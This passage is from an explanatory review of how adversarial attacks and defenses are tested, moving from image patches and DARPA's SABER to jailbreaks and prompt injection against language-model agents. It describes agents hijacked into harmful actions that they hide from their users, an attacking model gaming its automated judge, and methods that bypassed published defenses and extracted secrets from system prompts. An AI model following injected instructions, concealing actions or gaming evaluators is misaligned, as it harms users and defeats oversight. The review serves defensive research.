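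Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They defended the research on the ground that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

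The companies thus relied on Draper's argument while withholding what outsiders would need to check their claims. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the designs remain public, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires, and the delay gives users time to move to the new standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) had distinguished careful disclosure from slower research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports giving people time to respond to a dangerous discovery. But she argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,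 so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

Even brief secrecy can do harm. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of results, on lattices. Rumors spread before publication, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes the alarm they caused. When the papers came out, a review group of cryptographers found no practical break of any deployed standard.

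The case for delaying publication of an attack is weaker in machine learning than in cryptography. Delay helps if users can protect themselves in the meantime, and people who rely on older encryption can adopt new standards. But someone who breaks a vision defense can seldom recommend a sound replacement, so keeping quiet would leave users trusting a defense that doesn't work. A short delay still makes sense if users can switch the system off or put a person in charge of its decisions.

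### Public tests and scarce attackers

Publishing a test also lets defenders tune their work to it. A cipher contest avoids this because the designer commits to a design before the attackers respond. With a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, the attacks come first, and each new defense can be adjusted to them. Brown and colleagues wanted attackers to respond to published defenses, as in a cipher contest. Each new defense also had to withstand every adversarial example already submitted, so the test would have grown harder over time.

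Another remedy is to keep the attacks secret, as the industry consortium MLCommons later did in a test of language models. Secrecy prevents defenders from studying the attacks in advance, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the attacks are effective, which matters because weak attacks were the main reason earlier tests gave misleading results.

Neither remedy works if hardly anyone attacks. The vision contests had this problem, and so to some extent did HAWK's two years of review. Prizes may help, and a later contest against defenses for language models drew about 500 people. AI can also look for attacks, as it did with HAWK, but then someone has to check the results. Claude Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on 7-round AES, and two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Attacks on image classifiers are much easier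 to check, since anyone with the model can run the altered picture through it and see whether the label changes.

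## 2018 to 2026: tests compared with attacks in the field

AutoAttack, RobustBench and Mądry's public contests all limited the attacker to small changes to the pixels of a given picture. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, that papers on defenses seldom named a real attacker who would have to stay within such a limit. Someone who wants a car to ignore a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The criticism came from inside the field, since co-author Ian Goodfellow had introduced FGSM four years earlier.

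### What attackers do instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) extended the criticism beyond images. It reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with vision and 80% used standard benchmarks.

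In the few recorded security failures, by contrast, the attackers had mostly guessed or followed a rough rule of thumb, and had not exploited anything specific to machine learning. When the group examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector, it found no evidence of adversarial examples.

Attackers also get very little feedback from real systems. A black-box method such as Square Attack may need to query the model thousands of times for each picture. A spammer on Facebook faces several components, only some of which use machine learning, and may never learn whether, when or why the system reacted.

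Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable trace. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors.

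This is good evidence of what most attackers did up to 2022, but weaker evidence of what they could do, because a successful evasion may leave no record and simple methods stay popular only while they work. Defenders of sensitive systems may also care more about one capable attacker than about the average criminal.

The usual reply, which Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019, is that a model that fails the formal test with a small pixel budget will almost certainly fail harder ones. But a real attacker has more freedom than the formal one in some ways and less in others. A sticker can change its part of the picture by any amount, but the attacker can't choose the weather or the camera angle, and often doesn't know the model's weights. A model could therefore fail the formal test and still do fairly well on the street. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and adversarial patches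 are the best-studied case.

### Three ways to test a patch

Researchers can print a patch and photograph it, insert it into an existing photograph, or simulate the whole scene. The benchmark *REAP* takes the middle course, and its developers compared the three approaches:

| Method | Example | Realism | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print and photograph | APRICOT | The highest, since paper, light and camera are all real | Slow, so samples are small; printers, angles and lighting differ between papers |
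| Insert into a real photograph | REAP | Real scenes, with only the patch artificial | Cheap to repeat, but someone must first work out the angle and lighting in every photograph |
| Simulate everything | CARLA | The least realistic pictures | Exact control over cameras and objects, but varied scenes take a lot of work to build |

Many papers had inserted patches into pictures much more crudely, as upright squares at random positions with no correction for lighting. This let researchers test thousands of pictures quickly, but nobody knew how well the results predicted the effect of a printed patch.

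### Patches on 14,651 road signs

*REAP* contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, the software traces the outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it and usually finds four reference points, which determine how a flat patch would look from the camera's position. The developers checked the results by eye and corrected the errors.

A second correction adjusts the patch to the light. If $P$ is a pixel value in the digital patch, the software replaces it with

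$$P' = \alpha P + \beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus $\beta$. If a sign in shade has 20th and 80th percentiles of 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\alpha$ is 0.4, a white pixel in the patch becomes 0.5 and a black one becomes 0.1. The patch loses most of its contrast, as a printed one would in the same shade. Both corrections have usable gradients, so an attacker can optimize the patch through them.

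To check the corrections, the developers photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with rendered ones. The perspective correction reduced the error in the patch's corner positions by about a third, compared with only moving and resizing the patch.

They then attacked three object detectors, each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained on patches. The attacker knew the model and wanted the detector to miss a sign or mistake it for another kind. One patch had to work on every sign of a given kind, and the attacker could use only five photographs to design it. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabeled.

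| Detector | No patch | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 62.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 57.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

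With one patch per sign, the attacks failed on most signs even against undefended detectors, whereas small pixel changes fool undefended image classifiers almost every time. A model can therefore fail the formal test badly and still read most signs that carry a patch, which counts against a simple reading of the argument for small budgets. This doesn't make the detectors safe, because two large patches defeated every undefended detector on at least half of the signs. The developers consider patches of this size too conspicuous to be much of a threat, but that assumes someone sees them and acts, and a driverless car might pass the sign before then.

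The developers also ran the cruder kind of test for comparison. They designed patches on a single clean drawing of each kind of sign and pasted the result onto random backgrounds. For this they sorted the signs into 11 kinds by shape and size instead of 100, and gave the attacker 50 photographs for the realistic version. The figures are success rates for the smallest patch, counting only signs that the detector had found without it:

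| Detector | Drawn signs | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

Unrealistic tests can therefore overstate attacks as well as defenses. Here the crude test also understated the benefit of adversarial training, which cut the attack's success against Faster R-CNN by 40% on drawn signs but by 87% in real photographs. Researchers could not correct the crude figures by scaling them down, because the kinds of sign that were easiest to attack in one test were not reliably the easiest in the other. Lighting accounted for more of the difference than angle did. Without the lighting correction, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against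 Faster R-CNN.

A realistic scene doesn't guarantee a strong attack, and some of the results for the trained detectors look suspicious. DINO did better with patches than without them, which the developers attributed to overfitting to the patches used in training. They suspected that their attack was too weak and tried others. Against the trained Faster R-CNN, a patch designed on a different detector succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the white-box attack. By the 2019 guidelines, a white-box attack should never do worse than a transferred one. Fifty photographs may have been too few to produce a patch that works on other signs, but in that case a more patient attacker would do better. Designing a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate to 16.0%. The developers called their favorable verdict on adversarial training tentative, which seems right.

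### Patch defenses on screen and in front of a camera

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 published defenses under the same conditions for the first time. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch meant to hide people from a detector, then pasted the patches into pictures of people to produce 94,000 images.

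Under attack, the undefended detectors had an average precision of 30.7 out of 100 at finding people. The defenses NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised this to about 76. Their worst results differed more, at 55.8 for NutNet, 46.9 for NAPGuard and 41.0 for PAD. PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

Some earlier papers had ranked defenses by how accurately they located the patch. NAPGuard was clearly the best by that measure and NutNet was only average, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A defense can outline a patch imperfectly and still remove enough of it for the detector to recover, so ranking by location accuracy can favor a less effective defense.

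Zheng and colleagues next printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with a phone, varying the distance, the angle and the brightness of the light. The patches worked less well from farther away, with average precision at about 85% at 9 meters, the longest distance, compared with about 60% close up. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defenses. When the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch, the defenses' scores were 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles would therefore overstate a defense's performance, because a pedestrian walking toward a car stays within those 30 degrees.

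Most defenses that did well in the digital test also did well in the physical test with a camera. PAD was the exception, falling behind several defenses with lower digital scores. It still found and removed the printed patches, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them too, so the detector missed them. The digital test had shown little sign of this problem. However, the physical test averaged only 18 frames per patch across all combinations of distance, angle and light, so small differences between defenses mean little.

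The printed patches also came from a fixed set, which makes this a static test. In separate digital trials, Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against individual defenses. Several were easily beaten, but PAD held up well. They attributed PAD's result to its large, complex model, which they said makes gradients hard to follow. They also said that the randomness in another defense, DIFFender, makes attacks hard to train. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had overcome both difficulties in other defenses in 2018. PAD may be resistant, but the failure of an attack that had trouble following gradients is poor evidence of that.

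Patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog, were the hardest to defend against. Against one such attack, a defense called SAC raised average precision by less than 0.2 points. But these patches also did much less damage, so a defense had less to recover. Undefended detectors still scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 against an older, garish patch. Attackers who want to avoid notice seem to have to accept a weaker attack, at least with current methods.

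### Models that answer questions about a scene

Robots and vehicles increasingly use models that combine vision with language. Such a model might be given a picture of traffic and asked what the car ahead will do. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) built a platform for attacking these models, with 832 test cases from seven areas, including driving and robotic grasping. They ran 12 attacks on 13 models, which ranged from 7 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

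The attackers had no access to the target. They prepared each altered input once, using other models, and got one try. An attack counted as a success if the model answered wrongly, even if it would have done so anyway. Since the models got 32.9% of the questions wrong without any attack, that is the figure to compare the others with:

| What the attacker does | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% |
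| Changes only limited regions of the picture (PhysPatch) | 33.0% |
| Visibly blends in a second picture (ImageMix) | 44.8% |
| Adds a second image containing misleading text (FigStep) | 49.4% |
| Changes every pixel by up to 16 out of 255 (Chain-of-Attack) | 54.6% |
| Adds instructions to the text of the question (PromptInject) | 64.8% |

The attack that most resembles a real-world sticker had essentially no effect. The most effective attack requires control of the text the model receives, which someone holding a printed sign by the road doesn't have. An attacker who had broken into the software might have it, as might one whose words reach the model through a message or a web page. The ranking therefore depends as much on the attacker's access as on any property of the models.

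PhysPatch's failure is weak evidence that these models can resist patches. The attacker could not query the target or adjust the patch after a failure, and the pictures were altered digitally even though the tasks concerned the physical world. The results for text attacks are more worrying, because adding a sentence takes little skill. The best defense tested, BlueSuffix, which cleans up both the picture and the text, cut PromptInject's figure from 65.6% to 43.9% on nine of the models. Two defenses that cleaned only the picture barely changed it.

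Lou and colleagues gave some models tools to zoom in on or rotate parts of the picture before answering. When the picture had been attacked, the tools lowered the error rate by up to 5.7 percentage points for some models and raised it by up to 5.0 for others. The tools work on the same altered picture, so zooming in can also magnify the attacker's changes.

### SABER: attacking whole vehicles

DARPA wrote in *SABER*, its summary of the program that followed GARD, that researchers had typically tested attacks with "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. They often gave themselves the model's weights and direct control of its input, whereas an attacker in the field may have to steal the weights first.

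The solicitation for Bastian's program describes earlier results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, with the true figure unknown. This bound is less firm than it sounds, because attackers in the field can also use methods that laboratory tests left out. Bastian's examples in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* were tampering with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the systems that supply training data. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that the ways an enemy might combine such methods remained largely unexplored.

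SABER plans to use a red team, a group authorized to act as the enemy, in two nine-month exercises. Each exercise has experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline for the new ones.

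According to the solicitation, the team gets no passwords or preinstalled back doors, but the experiments will vary how much it knows about the target. DARPA told applicants that the levels of knowledge would range from white-box access to "hidden-box", and that the team would have to deal with several sensors at once. Comparing results across those levels could show how much of an attack's laboratory success depends on privileged access, which is the main uncertainty in the debate about realism.

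Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The goal is for $R$ to rise 40% above the baseline by the fourth experiment.

Including time and cost answers the complaint that researchers ignore the economics of an attack, but it creates a problem of its own. Suppose the three weights are equal and all the quantities run from 0 to 1:

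| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and costly, cuts speed by 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Quick and cheap, cuts speed by 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Doing nothing gets the best score. A heavy weight on $P$ would mostly fix this, and the slides also define a region of feasible attacks that may exclude such cases. But without the weights and the separate values of $P$, we couldn't tell from a rise in $R$ whether the attacks had become more damaging or only took less effort.

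The exercises also leave out attacks that bypass the AI, the option that Gilmer and colleagues had pointed to. The team may hack into the vehicle to change the model's weights or its sensor data, but it may not tamper with the steering directly. This restriction makes sense for a program about weaknesses in AI, but it means that SABER can't establish whether an enemy would attack the AI when a trench or a jammed radio might stop the vehicle more easily.

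In February 2026, DARPA awarded contracts worth $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The schedule allows four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If the schedule started in February, that exercise should have begun around June 2026 and will run into early 2027, followed by the drone exercise. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

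## 2023 to 2026: weak tests return with language models

Language models gave attackers two new aims. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's intent. Injection is most dangerous with agents, which are language models that can use tools to send mail, move money or delete files. Researchers soon proposed defenses against both, but these were harder to test than defenses for image classifiers.

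### Why programs struggle to attack text

Attacks on pictures change pixel values in small steps, but text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between two others. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes a gradient as if tokens could change gradually. It uses the gradient to guess which replacements might help, then tries them. Its goal is to find

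$$\arg\max_{x} \; P_\theta\left(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the attacker's text, $y^*$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $C$ inserts $x$ into everything else the model reads.

Attack texts are hard to find mainly because the gradient is a poor guide. The number of possible texts is a smaller obstacle, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{100}$ texts, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one small picture. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced GCG's gradient with random choices, and the attack on a small model worked at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time instead of 25%. A single GCG run took about an hour and a half on a high-end chip. Texts computed on the small model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet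 4.5.

Programs that use one language model to write attacks on another do better. One of these, TAP, keeps the most promising attempts and asks the attacking model to improve them. It succeeded 44.6% of the time against the small model, compared with 23.0% for GCG, but only 4.5% of the time against GPT-5. Some attacking models also refused to write attacks, and some wrote an injection that warned the target it was malicious.

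The strongest attacker against vision models was usually a short program, since nobody can adjust thousands of pixel values by hand. But people can write persuasive text unaided, and skilled people often beat programs at attacking language models. They are expensive to hire, though, and hard to include in a repeatable test.

### Unreliable judges

Many prompt injections are as easy to check as attacks on image classifiers, because a program can test whether the agent sent an email the attacker asked for. Checking a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer is harmful, and researchers with thousands of answers usually use another model for this.

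*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared jailbreak judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A defense could therefore look about ten times better just because its inventors chose the most lenient judge.

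Judges can also make attacks look too strong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right little more than half the time. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, leaving harder cases, so the four would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers.

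False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. An attack called Best-of-N may try 10,000 variations of one request, and researchers usually count a success if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

If $f$ is 0.1%, this chance is 63% after 1,000 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. When the study corrected for false alarms, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack in one comparison to the least successful. The correction may lower success rates too much, because it doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed.

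### Testing with old attacks

Faced with these difficulties, many developers of defenses went back to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defense papers typically reused a fixed list of known jailbreaks or injections, ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little computing power, or did both. They judged this testing worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

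Attacks that worked on older or weaker models are a poor test of newer, stronger ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, instead invited people to attack models in a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its final answer to the user.

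The organizers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A list collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable. Gray Swan's public set deliberately has this limitation. To prevent misuse, the company published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. It offers to run the full set on request.

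### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who included Carlini and Tramèr, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They attacked twelve published defenses, choosing for each one the method they thought most likely to work. All their attackers followed the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them:

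- **Gradient.** This was GCG, which they used on only one defense because they considered such attacks unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model makes five attempts in a row, sees the target's reply and a score after each, and has its own weights adjusted to favor what worked.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising texts, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The attack may query the target up to 800 times.
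- **People.** Contestants wrote injections by hand.

The twelve defenses belong to four families. The first, prompting defenses, adds text to the model's input. For example, Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The second family trains the model on examples of attacks. The third uses a separate filter to detect malicious text, much as the detectors of 2017 looked for altered pictures. The fourth relies on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. For example, Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while it reads a suspicious text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key.

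The table gives the best automated result the study reports for each defense, except for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters, where it gives the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Family | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
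| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for instance, had reported 2% for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. The search succeeded there 96% of the time. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the static attacks.

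The defenses failed in familiar ways. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step toward the user's request, so repeating that request did not stop them. Others looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block legitimate notes. The trained models had learned to resist a fixed set of attacks, like the early image networks trained on FGSM.

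MELON's failure shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this method. When Nasr and colleagues supplied a full description, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

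Results also depended on the model being defended. GPT-5 Mini held up better than the others:

| Defense on GPT-5 Mini | Static attack | Search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
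| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The static attack failed every time, even with no defense, so on this model a defense that did nothing would have scored perfectly. The search attack was more informative. PromptGuard made no difference against it. Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped, but PIGuard also stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues expected that more attempts would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't run them.

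### The contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text for the agent to find, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised any text that failed. They beat every challenge without knowing which defense, if any, they faced.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and in each scenario at least one person succeeded. This comparison favors the contestants, because it sets hundreds of people against one run of a program whose results varied a lot between runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds attacks a program misses, but weak evidence that a typical expert is better than the program.

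The success rate per attempt is harder to interpret, because contestants differed in skill and many submitted the same kind of text repeatedly. In one challenge, 9.3% of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, but this difference doesn't show that the filter helped attackers.

### Lessons and limits

Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons. Small static tests are misleading, and defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Automated attacks can expose a weak defense, but a defense that survives them may still be weak. Human attackers are still needed, and companies should tell them which defenses are in place. Automated judges are unreliable because attackers can exploit them. One of the study's own attacking models learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase,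 which showed nothing about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

They also noted that the success rates in the first table don't rank the defenses, because they tested each defense on the benchmarks its inventors had used. They put no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that took. Even so, the search was often quick. When it succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

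The study left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, injections could not have changed that plan, so the attack would have failed. Nasr and colleagues noted that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Their results are strong evidence against defenses that rely on a model to recognize or resist malicious text, but don't cover defenses that restrict what the agent can do.

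### Stronger attackers, lower scores

Other researchers have also found large gaps between static and adaptive tests. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight injection defenses in 2025, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on a small Qwen model. On average, the strongest static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive one 41.8%. MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign let through at most 50% of the adaptive attacks, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached. The two studies used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a weaker attacker could easily explain much of the difference.

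By the fall of 2026, existing attacks mostly failed against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents shared notes and tried up to 320 injections per scenario. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each defending model resisted the first 150 attempts.

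| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A tester who had only the two Flash models as attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. Argon resisted 87% of the time when the attacker was also Argon, and only 66% when that attacker used all 320 attempts.

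These figures may overstate the danger of theft or deletion. The attacker's goals were random and mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor, and a model might be less likely to obey a request to steal a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals on purpose, to test a model's ability to ignore stray instructions separately from its knowledge of security. They also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside the Gemini models.

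Few outsiders can repeat tests like these, because most researchers who build adaptive attacks on language models withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open attack they could run for comparison, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Language models therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack.

### What imperfect defenses are worth

Defenders can reasonably reply that few real attackers are as persistent as these researchers. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, provided nobody relies on them alone. Making an attack take more time or resources also helps, especially if the operator can spot repeated failures and shut the attacker out.

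How much a defense helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others. An operator who can hold attackers to one attempt is fairly well protected. But an attacker who plants injections in emails can send them to thousands of people, and even a 0.5% success rate would produce five victims per thousand.

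### Defenses outside the model

A different approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and uses ordinary software to check what it does. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations, from no defense to all the defenses combined. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in a model's hidden instructions. An attacking program, also run by a language model, then sent that model ten messages per round and learned from the replies.

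In tests of 25 rounds, most of the defenses looked good. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the instructions, for example, let through only minor leaks. When the attacks continued, this defense gave way in round 277, and the others that relied on instructions to the model had fallen by then. So had a screen for malicious messages. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (That is the published total, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks that the study describes would add up to 30,000.)

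This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches. If the model had spelled a secret backward or put it in code, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both could miss encoded or reworded leaks. The test shows that simple software reliably blocks exact copies however persuasive the attacker is, but it doesn't show that the secrets were safe. Their advice to keep secrets out of the model's instructions is sounder, because the model then can't reveal them.

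Without the filter, the combined defenses also did better than the study's headline suggests. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks produced any leak, and the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.30, so no secret got out in recognizable form. In another test, without added defenses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took ten. Each model was attacking itself, so Claude may have been a more resistant target, a less effective attacker, or both. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

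Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before they take effect. They pointed out that the inventors of such defenses, like those of the twelve broken ones, had relied mostly on static tests. They used a small open model as the agent and wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as routine, hoping the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it.

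| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks, though the agent also completed far fewer of its user's tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The adaptive result is less reassuring, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably weak, just like a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar products, suspected that the disguise had made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template and didn't optimize it. They also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions the rules already allow, which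 they name as the next experiment.

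## 2024 to 2026: shared testbeds for language models and agents

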